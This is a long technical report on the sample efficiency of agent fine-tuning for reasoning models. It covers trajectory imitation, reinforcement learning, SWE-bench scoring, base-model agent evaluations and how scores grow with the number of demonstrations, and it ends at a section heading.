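# Sample efficiency of agent fine-tuning for strong reasoning models

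## What is agent fine-tuning, and how is its sample efficiency counted?

Agent fine-tuning is extra training that teaches a language model to run commands, call tools, read the results and continue until it finishes a task. Pretraining produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and many also train it to write a long chain of thought before it answers, which makes it a reasoning model. Neither step guarantees a competent agent. A model that solves olympiad mathematics may still call a tool with malformed arguments, repeat the same failing command, or stop before changing any files.

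Sample efficiency is how much a training method achieves with a given amount of data. This report focuses on models that already reason well. If such a model has most of the ability an agent needs, a little training may bring that ability out, which researchers call elicitation. Teaching an ability the model lacks should take more data.

### One run, step by step

An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program called the scaffold (or harness). The scaffold gives the model a task and some tools. The model writes some reasoning and an action, the scaffold executes the action and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model submits its work or runs out of budget.

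OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a real bug report that makes a convenient example. In sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, because the code reads a variable named `kern` before giving it a value. A short successful run might go like this:

1. The scaffold hands over the bug report, a copy of the sympy code and one tool, a command line.
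2. The model reasons that it has to find the function, and writes a search command. The scaffold runs the search and returns a file name and a line number.
3. The model prints that part of the file. The code that comes back sets `kern` inside an `if` block but reads it after the block, whether or not the block ran.
4. The model runs the failing example from the report. The scaffold returns the same error.
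5. The model moves the offending line into the `if` block.
6. The model runs the example again, and this time gets `2*x/(x - 1)`.
7. The model submits.

Afterwards a grading program runs tests that the model never saw. One checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression for this input.

The full record of such a run is a trajectory. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents it as $\tau = (O_0, A_0, O_1, A_1, \dots, O_L)$, where each $O$ is an observation from the environment and each $A$ is an action. The model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule with weights $\theta$ that gives probabilities for the next action. The environment assigns the finished trajectory a reward $r(\tau)$, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

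Seven steps is short compared with coding trajectories, which often run to tens or hundreds of steps. Small error rates per step matter more on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would finish a seven-step task 87% of the time and a hundred-step task 13% of the time. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, and agent fine-tuning tries to teach recovery, among other things.

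### Imitation and trial and error

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on trajectories is training by imitation. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts many tasks in a scaffold. The researchers keep the runs that succeed and train the weaker model to reproduce the teacher's side of them. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the tokens of a trajectory, the word fragments that models read and write. The training then minimizes

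$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The mask $m_i$ is 1 for every token the teacher wrote and 0 for everything else, including the task description, file contents and error messages. In the sympy run, the search command counts towards the loss, but the printed code does not. The code stays in the context, so the model learns what to do after reading it but isn't trained to predict what a terminal will print. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies of this kind, also computes the loss only on the model's output. Its published formula, a weighted sum over agent data and ordinary conversations, lacks the minus sign that a loss needs.

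Agentic reinforcement learning uses no demonstrations. The model attempts a task several times, a program checks each result, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a reward of 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, with the average reward over a group of attempts as the baseline. If three attempts out of ten succeed, the baseline is 0.3, so each success scores 0.7 above it and each failure 0.3 below. If all ten fail, every reward equals the baseline and the model learns nothing, so reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

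Long runs make it harder still, because the training algorithm has to assign credit to dozens of actions from a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. Yang and colleagues avoided much of that difficulty by applying reinforcement learning only to code editing, which the model does in one turn, and then training the resulting model by imitation to act as an agent.

### Benchmarks and scores

Most recent studies of coding agents test them on bug reports like the one above. *SWE-bench* (2023) built a benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects, keeping 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with tests. The agent sees the report and the code as it stood before the fix. It passes if the tests for the bug now succeed and the tests for unrelated functions still do.

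OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of those tasks and threw out 68.3%, mostly because the description was vague or the tests could reject a correct fix. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this review. Most of them are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take an experienced developer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take over an hour.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Reviewers re-examined 138 tasks that o3 failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Leading models from three companies could also reproduce original fixes or task details from memory. This memorization is less of a problem for fine-tuning research than for comparisons between frontier models, because a before-and-after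 test starts from the same weights, and so from the same memorized material. But training might still make a model better at using a fix it has memorized, and the higher score would be mistaken for better agent skill.

Several other benchmarks appear often in this literature. The task counts for the coding and terminal benchmarks come from *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), and the description of SWE-bench Pro comes from the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

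| Benchmark | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fix 300 reported issues in projects beyond Python |
| SWE-bench Pro | Resolve 731 harder issues that need longer exploration of larger code bases |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | Complete 89 tasks at a command line; version 2.1 repairs 28 of them, so scores from the two versions do not compare |
| DeepSWE (the 2026 benchmark) | Carry out long coding tasks; a coding agent of July 2025 has the same name |
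| BrowseComp | Answer hard questions by searching the web |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that require combining several facts, here with a search tool |

The standard score is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt. Careful evaluators average it over several runs of the whole benchmark. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, one model's scores still varied between runs by about 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and about 2 points on the DeepSWE benchmark, so a gain of that size from a small dataset is weak evidence that the data helped.

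Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it for a task, evaluators make $n$ attempts, with $n \geq k$, count the $c$ successes, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all failures. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts pass, so pass@1 is 0.25 and the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.948. The shortcut $1-(1-0.25)^{10}$ gives 0.944, an underestimate of the kind that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes.

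In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the base model Qwen3-30B-A3B eight times on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 7.4% of the tasks in an average run and 24.2% in at least one run. There was no task that it solved all eight times. The gap between the two scores shows that the model can sometimes find the right sequence of actions, but not reliably. A little training is most likely to have a large effect on a model like this, though some of the successes in a pass@k figure are surely luck.

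Each of these scores measures a model and its scaffold together. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, in an early scaffold and 28.3% in a better one, with no training in between. For that reason, SWE-bench keeps a separate command-line-only comparison of models beside its leaderboard of whole systems. Kimi-Dev scores 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified in a fixed workflow that generates 40 patches and 40 tests per bug and selects one patch. Its pass@1 as an agent, with one attempt per bug, is 48.6%.

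### The early studies

Until 2023, most people who built language agents relied on prompting. They put a few worked examples into the context for the model to follow, often in a format called ReAct that alternates thoughts, actions and observations. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) instead trained other models to imitate 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories, collected on HotpotQA with a Google search tool. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 14.8% to 26.2% for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and from 31.4% to 39.2% for GPT-3.5. Training also made GPT-3.5 less sensitive to search failures. When the search returned nothing half the time, its score fell to 33.6%, while the prompted version's fell to 20.8%.

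AgentTuning appeared in the same month and covered more kinds of task. Its six included household chores in a text game, online shopping and database queries. Zeng and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat models on 1,866 GPT-4 trajectories mixed with ordinary conversations. The 70-billion-parameter model went from 6% to 86% on the household game. On six tasks outside the training data, its combined score rose from 0.51 to 1.40, close to GPT-3.5's 1.49. Before this training, the models had mostly failed in elementary ways, by repeating themselves or issuing invalid actions, and the researchers concluded that the models already had the ability and training had activated it.

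The paper's control experiments complicate that reading. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.67 on the unfamiliar tasks after training on the mixture, 0.64 after training on conversations alone, and 0.09 after training on trajectories alone. At that size, adding trajectories to the conversations contributed almost nothing to transfer, and training on trajectories alone hurt it. Only the largest model gained clearly from the combination, scoring 1.40, compared with 0.98 for conversations alone.

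Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Agent-FLAN* that a model trained on this kind of data learned the rigid format very quickly, while its loss on the content stayed high. They rewrote most of the trajectories as natural conversation, rebalanced the mixture towards reasoning, and added examples in which the right response is to call no tool. This produced 24,703 examples, or 18.1 million tokens. Llama-2-7B trained on them averaged 41.7 over five benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for their reproduction of AgentTuning with the same amount of data. The first quarter of the examples produced the largest share of the improvement on HotpotQA. Datasets still kept growing, with *AgentBank* (2024) passing 50,000 trajectories and the training mixture in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* holding about 430,000.

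### What counts as a little training

Headlines tend to give the number of trajectories, which is a poor basis for comparison because trajectories vary so much in length. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent on only 78 trajectories, but they average 42,400 tokens and the longest has 152,000, so the set holds about 3.3 million tokens. Seventy-eight question-and-answer pairs of 500 tokens each would hold 39,000, less than one average LIMI trajectory. Agent-FLAN has 317 times as many examples as LIMI, but they average roughly 730 tokens, so it has only five and a half times as many tokens.

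Token counts are also an imperfect measure of training data, because the mask lets only the tokens the teacher wrote enter the loss. When an agent prints long files, those tokens are a small part of the trajectory. Two datasets with equal token counts can therefore contain very different amounts of demonstration.

An optimizer step is one update of the weights, computed from a batch of examples. At Agent-FLAN's batch size of 32, one pass over its agent examples takes about 770 steps, and one pass over 78 examples would take three. A trainer can go over a small set many times, so training on few examples can still take a lot of computation.

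The number of tasks also matters and is easy to overlook. Zeng and colleagues started with 35,341 task instructions and ended up with 1,866 trajectories after filtering. Anyone who downloads the finished dataset doesn't have to repeat that filtering. Reinforcement learning can use many attempts without any demonstrations. Yang and colleagues sampled ten attempts at each of 1,024 problems, and every problem needed a working environment and tests to judge the result.

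Money should in principle work as a measure of sample efficiency, but only if the total includes every expense. FireAct reports that a fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5 cost about $10. For open models, it mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA training processed 5.4 examples per second on a single consumer graphics card, so a pass over 500 examples takes about a minute and a half. Neither figure includes the GPT-4 calls that produced the training trajectories.

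The largest omission from a sample count is usually the training behind the prior, meaning the model as it stands before agent fine-tuning. Kimi-Dev was fine-tuned into an agent on 5,000 trajectories, but Yang and colleagues had already put its base model through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on about 150 billion tokens of bug reports, code changes and related material. Those tokens count for a developer who starts from the base model and has to repeat the mid-training, but not for someone who downloads the finished weights.

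### Speed, gain and ceiling

Even with an agreed unit, "sample-efficient" can mean that a model needs little data to reach a fixed score, that it gains a lot from each added example, or that it has a high score when more data stops helping. FireAct shows that these measures can favor different models. GPT-3.5 scored about 35 on HotpotQA after 100 trajectories, and Llama-2-13B needed 1,000 to match it, so GPT-3.5 was ten times as efficient by the data needed for a fixed score. But Llama-2-7B gained more per example than GPT-3.5, improving by 11.4 points after 500 trajectories, compared with 7.8 for GPT-3.5 on the same data. Llama-2-7B had more room to improve because it started so low, and it still finished 13 points behind.

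It is harder to tell when more data stops helping. GPT-3.5 improved only marginally after 200 trajectories, but most of the Llama models were still improving at 1,000, where the experiment ended, so we don't know where they would level off. A study that stops at a few hundred examples can show that a small dataset helps a great deal, but it can't rule out that a larger one would have helped more.

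The curve also doesn't have to rise at the start. The Llama models failed to learn even the ReAct format from 100 or 200 trajectories. When *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) repeated the FireAct recipe with 162 HotpotQA trajectories from ChatGPT, the trained agent scored 27.8, while prompting with six examples scored about 32. On another question set, StrategyQA, 283 trajectories were enough to beat prompting. At least for models with weak priors, there seems to be a threshold number of demonstrations below which fine-tuning has no effect or does harm. A central question is whether strong reasoning models have one too.

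The answer matters to developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Such a developer could leave out agent trajectories and agentic reinforcement learning, so that the model reasons well but performs poorly as an agent. Whether this would prevent autonomy or only delay it depends largely on how many examples someone else would need to supply the missing training.

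## How well do models act as agents before any agent fine-tuning?

The number of examples needed to turn a model into an agent depends on how much of the job the model can already do. That is hard to test on a base model, which only continues text, because scaffolds require a model to follow instructions and write tool calls in a prescribed syntax. In an ordinary scaffold, a base model often produces malformed actions, so its score mostly reflects this mismatch. Fine-tuning it first would fix the format but would also change the model being tested.

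In October 2026, Qin and colleagues published a way around this, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation). It adapts the scaffold to the model without changing the model's weights.

### Running a base model as an agent

ASAP formats an agent run as a log for the model to continue. Each step in the log has free-form thinking under a heading, a command between two tags, and the command's output between two other tags. The model writes the thinking and the command. The scaffold stops the model at the command's closing tag, runs the command, adds the output to the log and has the model continue. A run lasts at most 30 steps.

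The first three steps of the log come from another model's run on the same task. Qin and colleagues took these steps from three post-trained models (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7) and gave every base model the same three steps for a given task. They also made the scaffold respond to two common failures. If the model submits before changing any file, or keeps repeating a command, the scaffold gives it one hint. If the model does the same thing again, the run ends.

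Three borrowed steps can help a lot. In the sympy example, they could cover finding the function, printing the file and reproducing the error, which leaves only the fix. Qin and colleagues checked that the openings did not give away the solution, and they stopped at three steps because longer openings began to include parts of it. When they left the opening out on a random sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 fell from 33% to 24% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a base model from Alibaba, and from 42% to 28% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. The models therefore kept roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of their scores without the opening.

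The log's format mattered even more. When Qin and colleagues wrote the whole log in JSON, a rigid data format that many tool interfaces use, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 4% of the sample and MiMo-V2.5 solved 15%. The weights and tasks were the same. Testing Qwen only in JSON would have made it look almost incapable as an agent.

### What six base models scored

The full evaluation ran each model eight times on all 500 tasks, in two coding-agent scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. In the model names, "35B-A3B" means 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

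| Base model | SWE-agent: pass@1 | pass@8 | Tasks solved in all 8 runs | OpenHands: pass@1 | pass@8 | Tasks solved in all 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 24.2% | 0 | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 0 | 4.7% | 18.2% | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 41.4% | 4 | 19.7% | 44.8% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 46.6% | 16 | 33.0% | 55.4% | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 67 | 39.2% | 61.8% | 69 |
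| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 82 | 37.5% | 60.8% | 70 |

The top scores are high for models that had no instruction tuning stage. Model size explains little of the variation in scores. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solves more than four times as many tasks in SWE-agent as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of almost the same size from one generation earlier. GLM-4.5, with 355 billion parameters, does worse than a Qwen model with 9 billion.

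Memorization may explain some of the gap between generations, since newer models have had more chances to train on the original fixes. The gap is smaller on other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the newer Qwen model scores 26.7% and the older one 13.8%, and on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the web-search benchmark, they score 26.3% and 17.4%. Looking up the answer online during the run is a less likely explanation, since Qin and colleagues found that the model seemed to search for a reference solution in only 17 of 24,000 coding runs.

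Even the stronger models are inconsistent. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in SWE-agent solved 281 tasks at least once but only 67 every time. Training could make it reliable on many of the other 214 without teaching it new knowledge. The older Qwen3-30B-A3B solved fewer tasks at least once, and it succeeded in only 30% of its runs on those tasks, compared with 61% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the tasks it solved.

Successes are also heavily concentrated in certain tasks. If every task had the same 34.2% chance of success, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would have solved about 96% of them at least once in eight runs. It solved 56%, so it had little or no chance of solving a large share of the tasks. Whether fine-tuning can help with those tasks is a separate question from whether it can make the model consistent on the rest.

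### Elicitation or teaching

The two main hypotheses about agent fine-tuning are that it elicits abilities the model already has and that it teaches new ones. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why the difference matters for safety: people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, while teaching a missing one takes more information. They also point out that a model with a latent ability it never shows can start from the same score as a model that lacks the ability, which the JSON result illustrates.

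Their proposed measure is the amount of usable information that the model absorbs in training. Let $\theta_{i-1}$ be the weights just before the model trains on example $i$, with input $x_i$ and correct output $y_i$. Let $\ell$ be the loss, meaning how badly the model predicts that output, and let $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

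$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \right]$$

Each term compares the model's prediction when it first sees an example with the finished model's predictions on new examples. If the model learns the task after three examples, only the first few terms are large and the total is small, whereas slow improvement over ten thousand examples makes the total large.

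Experiments on ordinary language tasks suggest that elicitation can take very little fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. But the tasks in *Bits That Count* include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, and the results may not hold for agent runs where dozens of actions depend on one another.

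Teaching a skill can take many examples just because the skill has many parts. Donoway and colleagues use a toy model in which a skill has $n$ separate parts and each example shows one part at random. Seeing every part takes an average of $n(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n})$ examples, which is about 72 for 20 parts and about 1,200 for 200. An agent trajectory shows many parts at once, so fewer trajectories could be enough.

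The elicitation hypothesis predicts that an agent's scores will rise steeply over the first fine-tuning examples and then level off. Pass@1 should climb towards the pass@k the model had before fine-tuning, while pass@k at large $k$ should barely change. A model with a better prior should need fewer demonstrations, which Yang and colleagues tested with Kimi-Dev. Under this hypothesis, the examples only bring out a general ability, so the gain should also carry over to tools absent from the training data.

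If fine-tuning mostly teaches the model new skills, performance should keep improving as the training data grows, perhaps faster once the examples cover enough of the skill. The model should become able to solve tasks that it had failed in every one of many attempts. The gains should also be more limited to the kinds of tasks and tools in the training data.

Both hypotheses can be true of the same training run, for different parts of the skill. A fast early gain is also ambiguous, because models learn formats quickly. Switching from JSON to the better log format raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score by 29 points without any training. A small dataset that taught the model to write valid JSON commands might produce a similar jump, which would be little evidence of whether the model had learned to debug.

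### What training adds to a base model

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about pass@k directly. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and 100 HotpotQA questions in which the second search depends on what the first one finds. Before any agent training, the model solved 77 of the questions at least once in 64 attempts each. It solved 81 after reinforcement learning on 200 training problems, and 73 after supervised fine-tuning on the same 200.

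The evidence is thin for their conclusion that reinforcement learning taught the agent to solve new problems. After training, the agent solved five questions it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't show that the agent couldn't solve it, because an agent with a true success rate of 1 in 200 would fail all 64 attempts 73% of the time. Their analysis of the agent's searches finds that reinforcement learning mostly changed how often the model used strategies it already had, which sounds more like elicitation.

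The harm from imitation is better supported. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained agent didn't, and the reverse was true of only one question. The untrained agent tried an average of 40 different search sequences per question, compared with 15 for the imitation-trained agent, which had copied a narrow way of searching and lost some of the methods that used to work. The experiment used a single 7-billion-parameter model and constructed demonstrations, so a strong reasoning model might respond differently.

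Qin and colleagues compared two of their base models with the developers' own post-trained versions, which had extensive further training. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B went from 34.2% to 49.4%, still below the base model's pass@8 of 56.2%, as one would expect if post-training mainly made the model more consistent. MiMo-V2.5 went from 37.7% to 74.0%, well above its base pass@8 of 59.4%. Either post-training taught it something new, or the base model would have solved many more tasks with more than eight attempts. Eight attempts are too few to tell, because the base model's score was still rising by almost 6 points between four attempts and eight. The comparison is also inexact because the post-trained models ran in the original SWE-agent scaffold, without ASAP's borrowed opening or hints.

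In the logs, the base models could already search, edit and test to some extent, but they were much worse at recovering from a failure and at finishing. Qwen's base model ran tests in 86% of its runs, but after a failed test it made a valid new edit only 32% of the time, compared with 64% after post-training. MiMo's base model explicitly submitted its work in 27% of runs, compared with 89% for the post-trained version.

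In an appendix to the ASAP study, Qin and colleagues gave four of the base models the same lighter supervised fine-tuning (70,000 examples), then ran them in SWE-agent three times.

| Model | Base pass@1 under ASAP | Pass@1 after fine-tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1% | 18.7% | +11.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 19.6% | +12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% | +2.7 |
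| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 37.5% | +3.2 |

The models ranked in the same order before and after training, which suggests that what a model learned in pretraining still matters after light training. But there are only four models, and the order of the bottom two is not meaningful, because they are less than a point apart both times and swap places in OpenHands. The strongest base model did stay well ahead, and the two weakest caught up somewhat. Even after training on all 70,000 examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored lower than Qwen3.5-9B did before any of this training. The "change" column understates the effect of the training, because the base scores include help from the borrowed opening.

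### The pretraining stage that added trajectories

Qin and colleagues also studied the pretraining of their own 30-billion-parameter model, which had five stages. Stage 1 used general text. Stage 2 added higher-quality data, including question-answering and instruction-following examples, but no agent trajectories. Stage 3 introduced trajectory-like data and lengthened the context, the amount of text the model can handle, from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. Stages 4 and 5 kept the trajectory-like data and extended the context to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens.

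The model solved 10.15% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt at the end of stage 2, 22.95% two-thirds of the way through stage 3, and 27.30% at the end of stage 3. The last two stages raised the score only to 29.95% and 30.65%.

During stage 2, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, so the model had nearly mastered the interface before it saw any trajectories. Yet only 36% of its runs ended with a patch that could be applied to the code. In stage 3 that share rose to 64%. That increase alone would have raised the score to about 18%, and the rest of the rise came from patches being correct more often.

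The longer context may also explain the improvement, because stage 3 introduced it along with the trajectories. An agent's log soon exceeds 8,000 tokens, so the stage 2 model needed a technique that extends the context past its trained length. A model that loses track of a long log might well repeat commands and give up early, and both became less common in stage 3. No version of the model had the longer context without the trajectories, so the study can't separate their effects. They are also hard to separate in practice, since trajectories are long documents. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, mid-training on agent traces provided some of the benefit of a dedicated long-context stage.

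Other evidence suggests that pretraining data matters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex, describes a model with strong results in mathematics and programming. Its developers found that reasoning traces alone were not enough for strong agent performance, and that adding tool interactions during pretraining improved the results of later supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the simplest form of the elicitation hypothesis, which holds that good reasoning already contains everything an agent needs.

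### "Base model" no longer means "never saw agent data"

Yandex's model has "Base" in its name, although its training included a dedicated stage for reasoning and agentic interaction. Qin and colleagues also call their model a base model after three training stages that included trajectories. The term now describes a model's place in the developer's pipeline, not what was in its training data.

Pretraining can include a huge amount of trajectory data, which a count of fine-tuning demonstrations would leave out. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), from the same Tencent lab as several of the ASAP researchers, describes a model with 2 billion parameters whose pretraining data included 200 billion tokens of trajectories. Of these, 70 billion came from code execution and 60 billion from research tasks, with the rest covering mathematics, structured reasoning and tool use. The total is about 60,000 times the number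 of tokens in LIMI's 78 trajectories.

At least one model family in the ASAP comparison has the same complication. *GLM-4.5* (2025), by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a mid-training stage that includes large-scale synthetic agent trajectories. If the released base weights come from after that stage, GLM-4.5's 16% was measured after some agent training, and it shows that such data doesn't guarantee a strong base agent. The stage 2 checkpoint, at 10.15%, is a cleaner example of a model trained without deliberately added agent data, though even ordinary pretraining text contains plenty of shell logs.

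A developer who skipped agent fine-tuning but left agent trajectories in the pretraining data would release a model that already had much of the skill. To release a weak agent, the developer would also have to keep those trajectories out of the pretraining data.

### A strong reasoner that was a weak agent

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a well-known early example of a model with strong reasoning and little agent training. DeepSeek trained it mainly on mathematics, coding problems and other questions with checkable answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model without the long reasoning training, scored 39.2%. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, R1 outperformed 96.3% of human competitors and V3 outperformed 58.7%.

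Much less of this carried over to practical software work. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored 49.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. Both were run in Agentless, a fixed workflow in which the model doesn't choose its own next step, so the scores don't show how R1 would have done as an agent. DeepSeek said R1 was worse than V3 at function calling, multi-turn conversation and JSON output, all of which an agent in an ordinary scaffold relies on. It also said the gain in software engineering was small because slow evaluation had so far limited reinforcement learning on such tasks.

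R1's limits are weak evidence of what current models can do. By August 2025, GLM-4.5's developers were putting agent trajectories into mid-training, and their finished model scored 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified. But R1 is still a useful example of what a developer might get by training heavily on reasoning without agent training. DeepSeek's paper doesn't report how many demonstrations would have closed the gap. R1's poor function calling and JSON output could have been mostly a formatting problem, which a small dataset might fix, or R1 might also have lacked habits of recovery and completion, as the ASAP base models did.

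## How much do dozens or thousands of demonstrations add?

Several research groups have fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model Alibaba released in 2024, on anywhere from a few hundred to about 313,000 agent trajectories. The model writes good code and follows instructions, but it has no training in long chains of thought, and it solves only 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands scaffold. Because all the groups started from the same weights, their results form a rough curve of score against number of demonstrations.

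### From 500 trajectories to 313,000

SWE-Gym (2024), an early dataset for training coding agents, has 2,438 real issues from 11 Python projects, each with an environment where an agent can run the tests. Training on fewer than 500 successful trajectories from such tasks raised the model's score to 20.6%. SWE-smith made tasks easier to produce by planting bugs in working code, and training the same model on 5,016 trajectories gave a score of 40.2%.

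*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pooled tasks from SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and two similar collections. Two open-weight teacher models attempted each task 3 to 12 times. After filtering, the researchers trained a model on 12,567 trajectories, and it scored 57.8%.

The largest set of demonstrations comes from NVIDIA's *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which used two kinds of teacher trajectory. For the first kind, the teacher could read and edit files but not run the project's code, so nobody had to build a working environment for each project. This yielded 300,000 trajectories from 150,000 pull requests. For the second kind, the teacher worked in full environments and produced about 13,200 trajectories. Training on the second kind alone gave 55.7%, and training on both in sequence gave 62.2%.

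Two other studies started from different models. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned two base models into agents using successful runs by Moonshot's Kimi K2. *OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) released 207,489 trajectories in nine programming languages and trained several versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on them.

| Starting model | Training data | Teacher | Trajectories | Before | After |
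|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-Gym | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | under 500 | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | 6.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-Master | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | 12,567 | 6.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-HERO, runs with execution only | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 13,200 | 6.2% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-HERO, both kinds | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 313,000 | 6.2% | 62.2% |
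| Qwen2.5-72B base | SWE-Gym tasks | Kimi K2 | under 4,900 | no score | 43.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air base | SWE-Gym tasks | Kimi K2 | under 4,900 | no score | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Open-SWE-Traces, runs without written reasoning | Qwen3.5-122B | about 100,000 | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Open-SWE-Traces, all | Qwen3.5-122B, MiniMax-M2.5 | 207,489 | 50.0% | 60.2% |

All scores are on SWE-bench Verified. The 6.2% comes from a single measurement in OpenHands and is the starting score in every row with that model, although some teams tested their trained models in other scaffolds.

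The gap between 6.2% and 62.2% is 56 points. SWE-Gym's few hundred trajectories cover 26% of that gap, SWE-smith's 5,016 cover 61%, and SWE-HERO's 13,200 cover 88%. The other 300,000 trajectories add the last 12%.

The teachers also improved between 2024 and 2026, so the curve reflects better data as well as more data, and it probably understates what a few hundred trajectories could do today. Wang and colleagues' result supports this. They don't give the size of their training set, but they ran Kimi K2 through the SWE-Gym tasks twice and kept only the successes, so it contains at most 4,876 trajectories. The true number is probably much lower, because SWE-Master's two teachers solved only 1,068 of the 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks, even with more attempts per task. If Kimi K2 solved no more tasks than that, at most about 2,100 trajectories took Qwen2.5-72B from a base model to an agent that scores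 43%. SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter model scored lower with more than twice as many trajectories.

The gain also depends heavily on where the model starts. Open-SWE-Traces added 34 points to the Instruct version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was a weak agent, and 10 points to the Coder version, which Alibaba had already trained for agentic coding. The full dataset brought the Coder version only about 4 points above the Instruct version trained on half of it. (The paper's headline figure of 61.7% comes from another scaffold, SWE-agent, so it doesn't compare directly with the 50.0% before training.)

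Ahmad and colleagues also tested a rival model trained from the same Instruct weights on 71,000 Python trajectories from 25,000 pull requests. They report 24,000 trajectories from 4,500 pull requests for their own comparable data, apparently counting only Python. The rival scored 59.2% in their evaluation, about 3 points more than the Instruct model, with three times as many trajectories and more than five times as many pull requests.

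### What SWE-Master's 60,000 samples were

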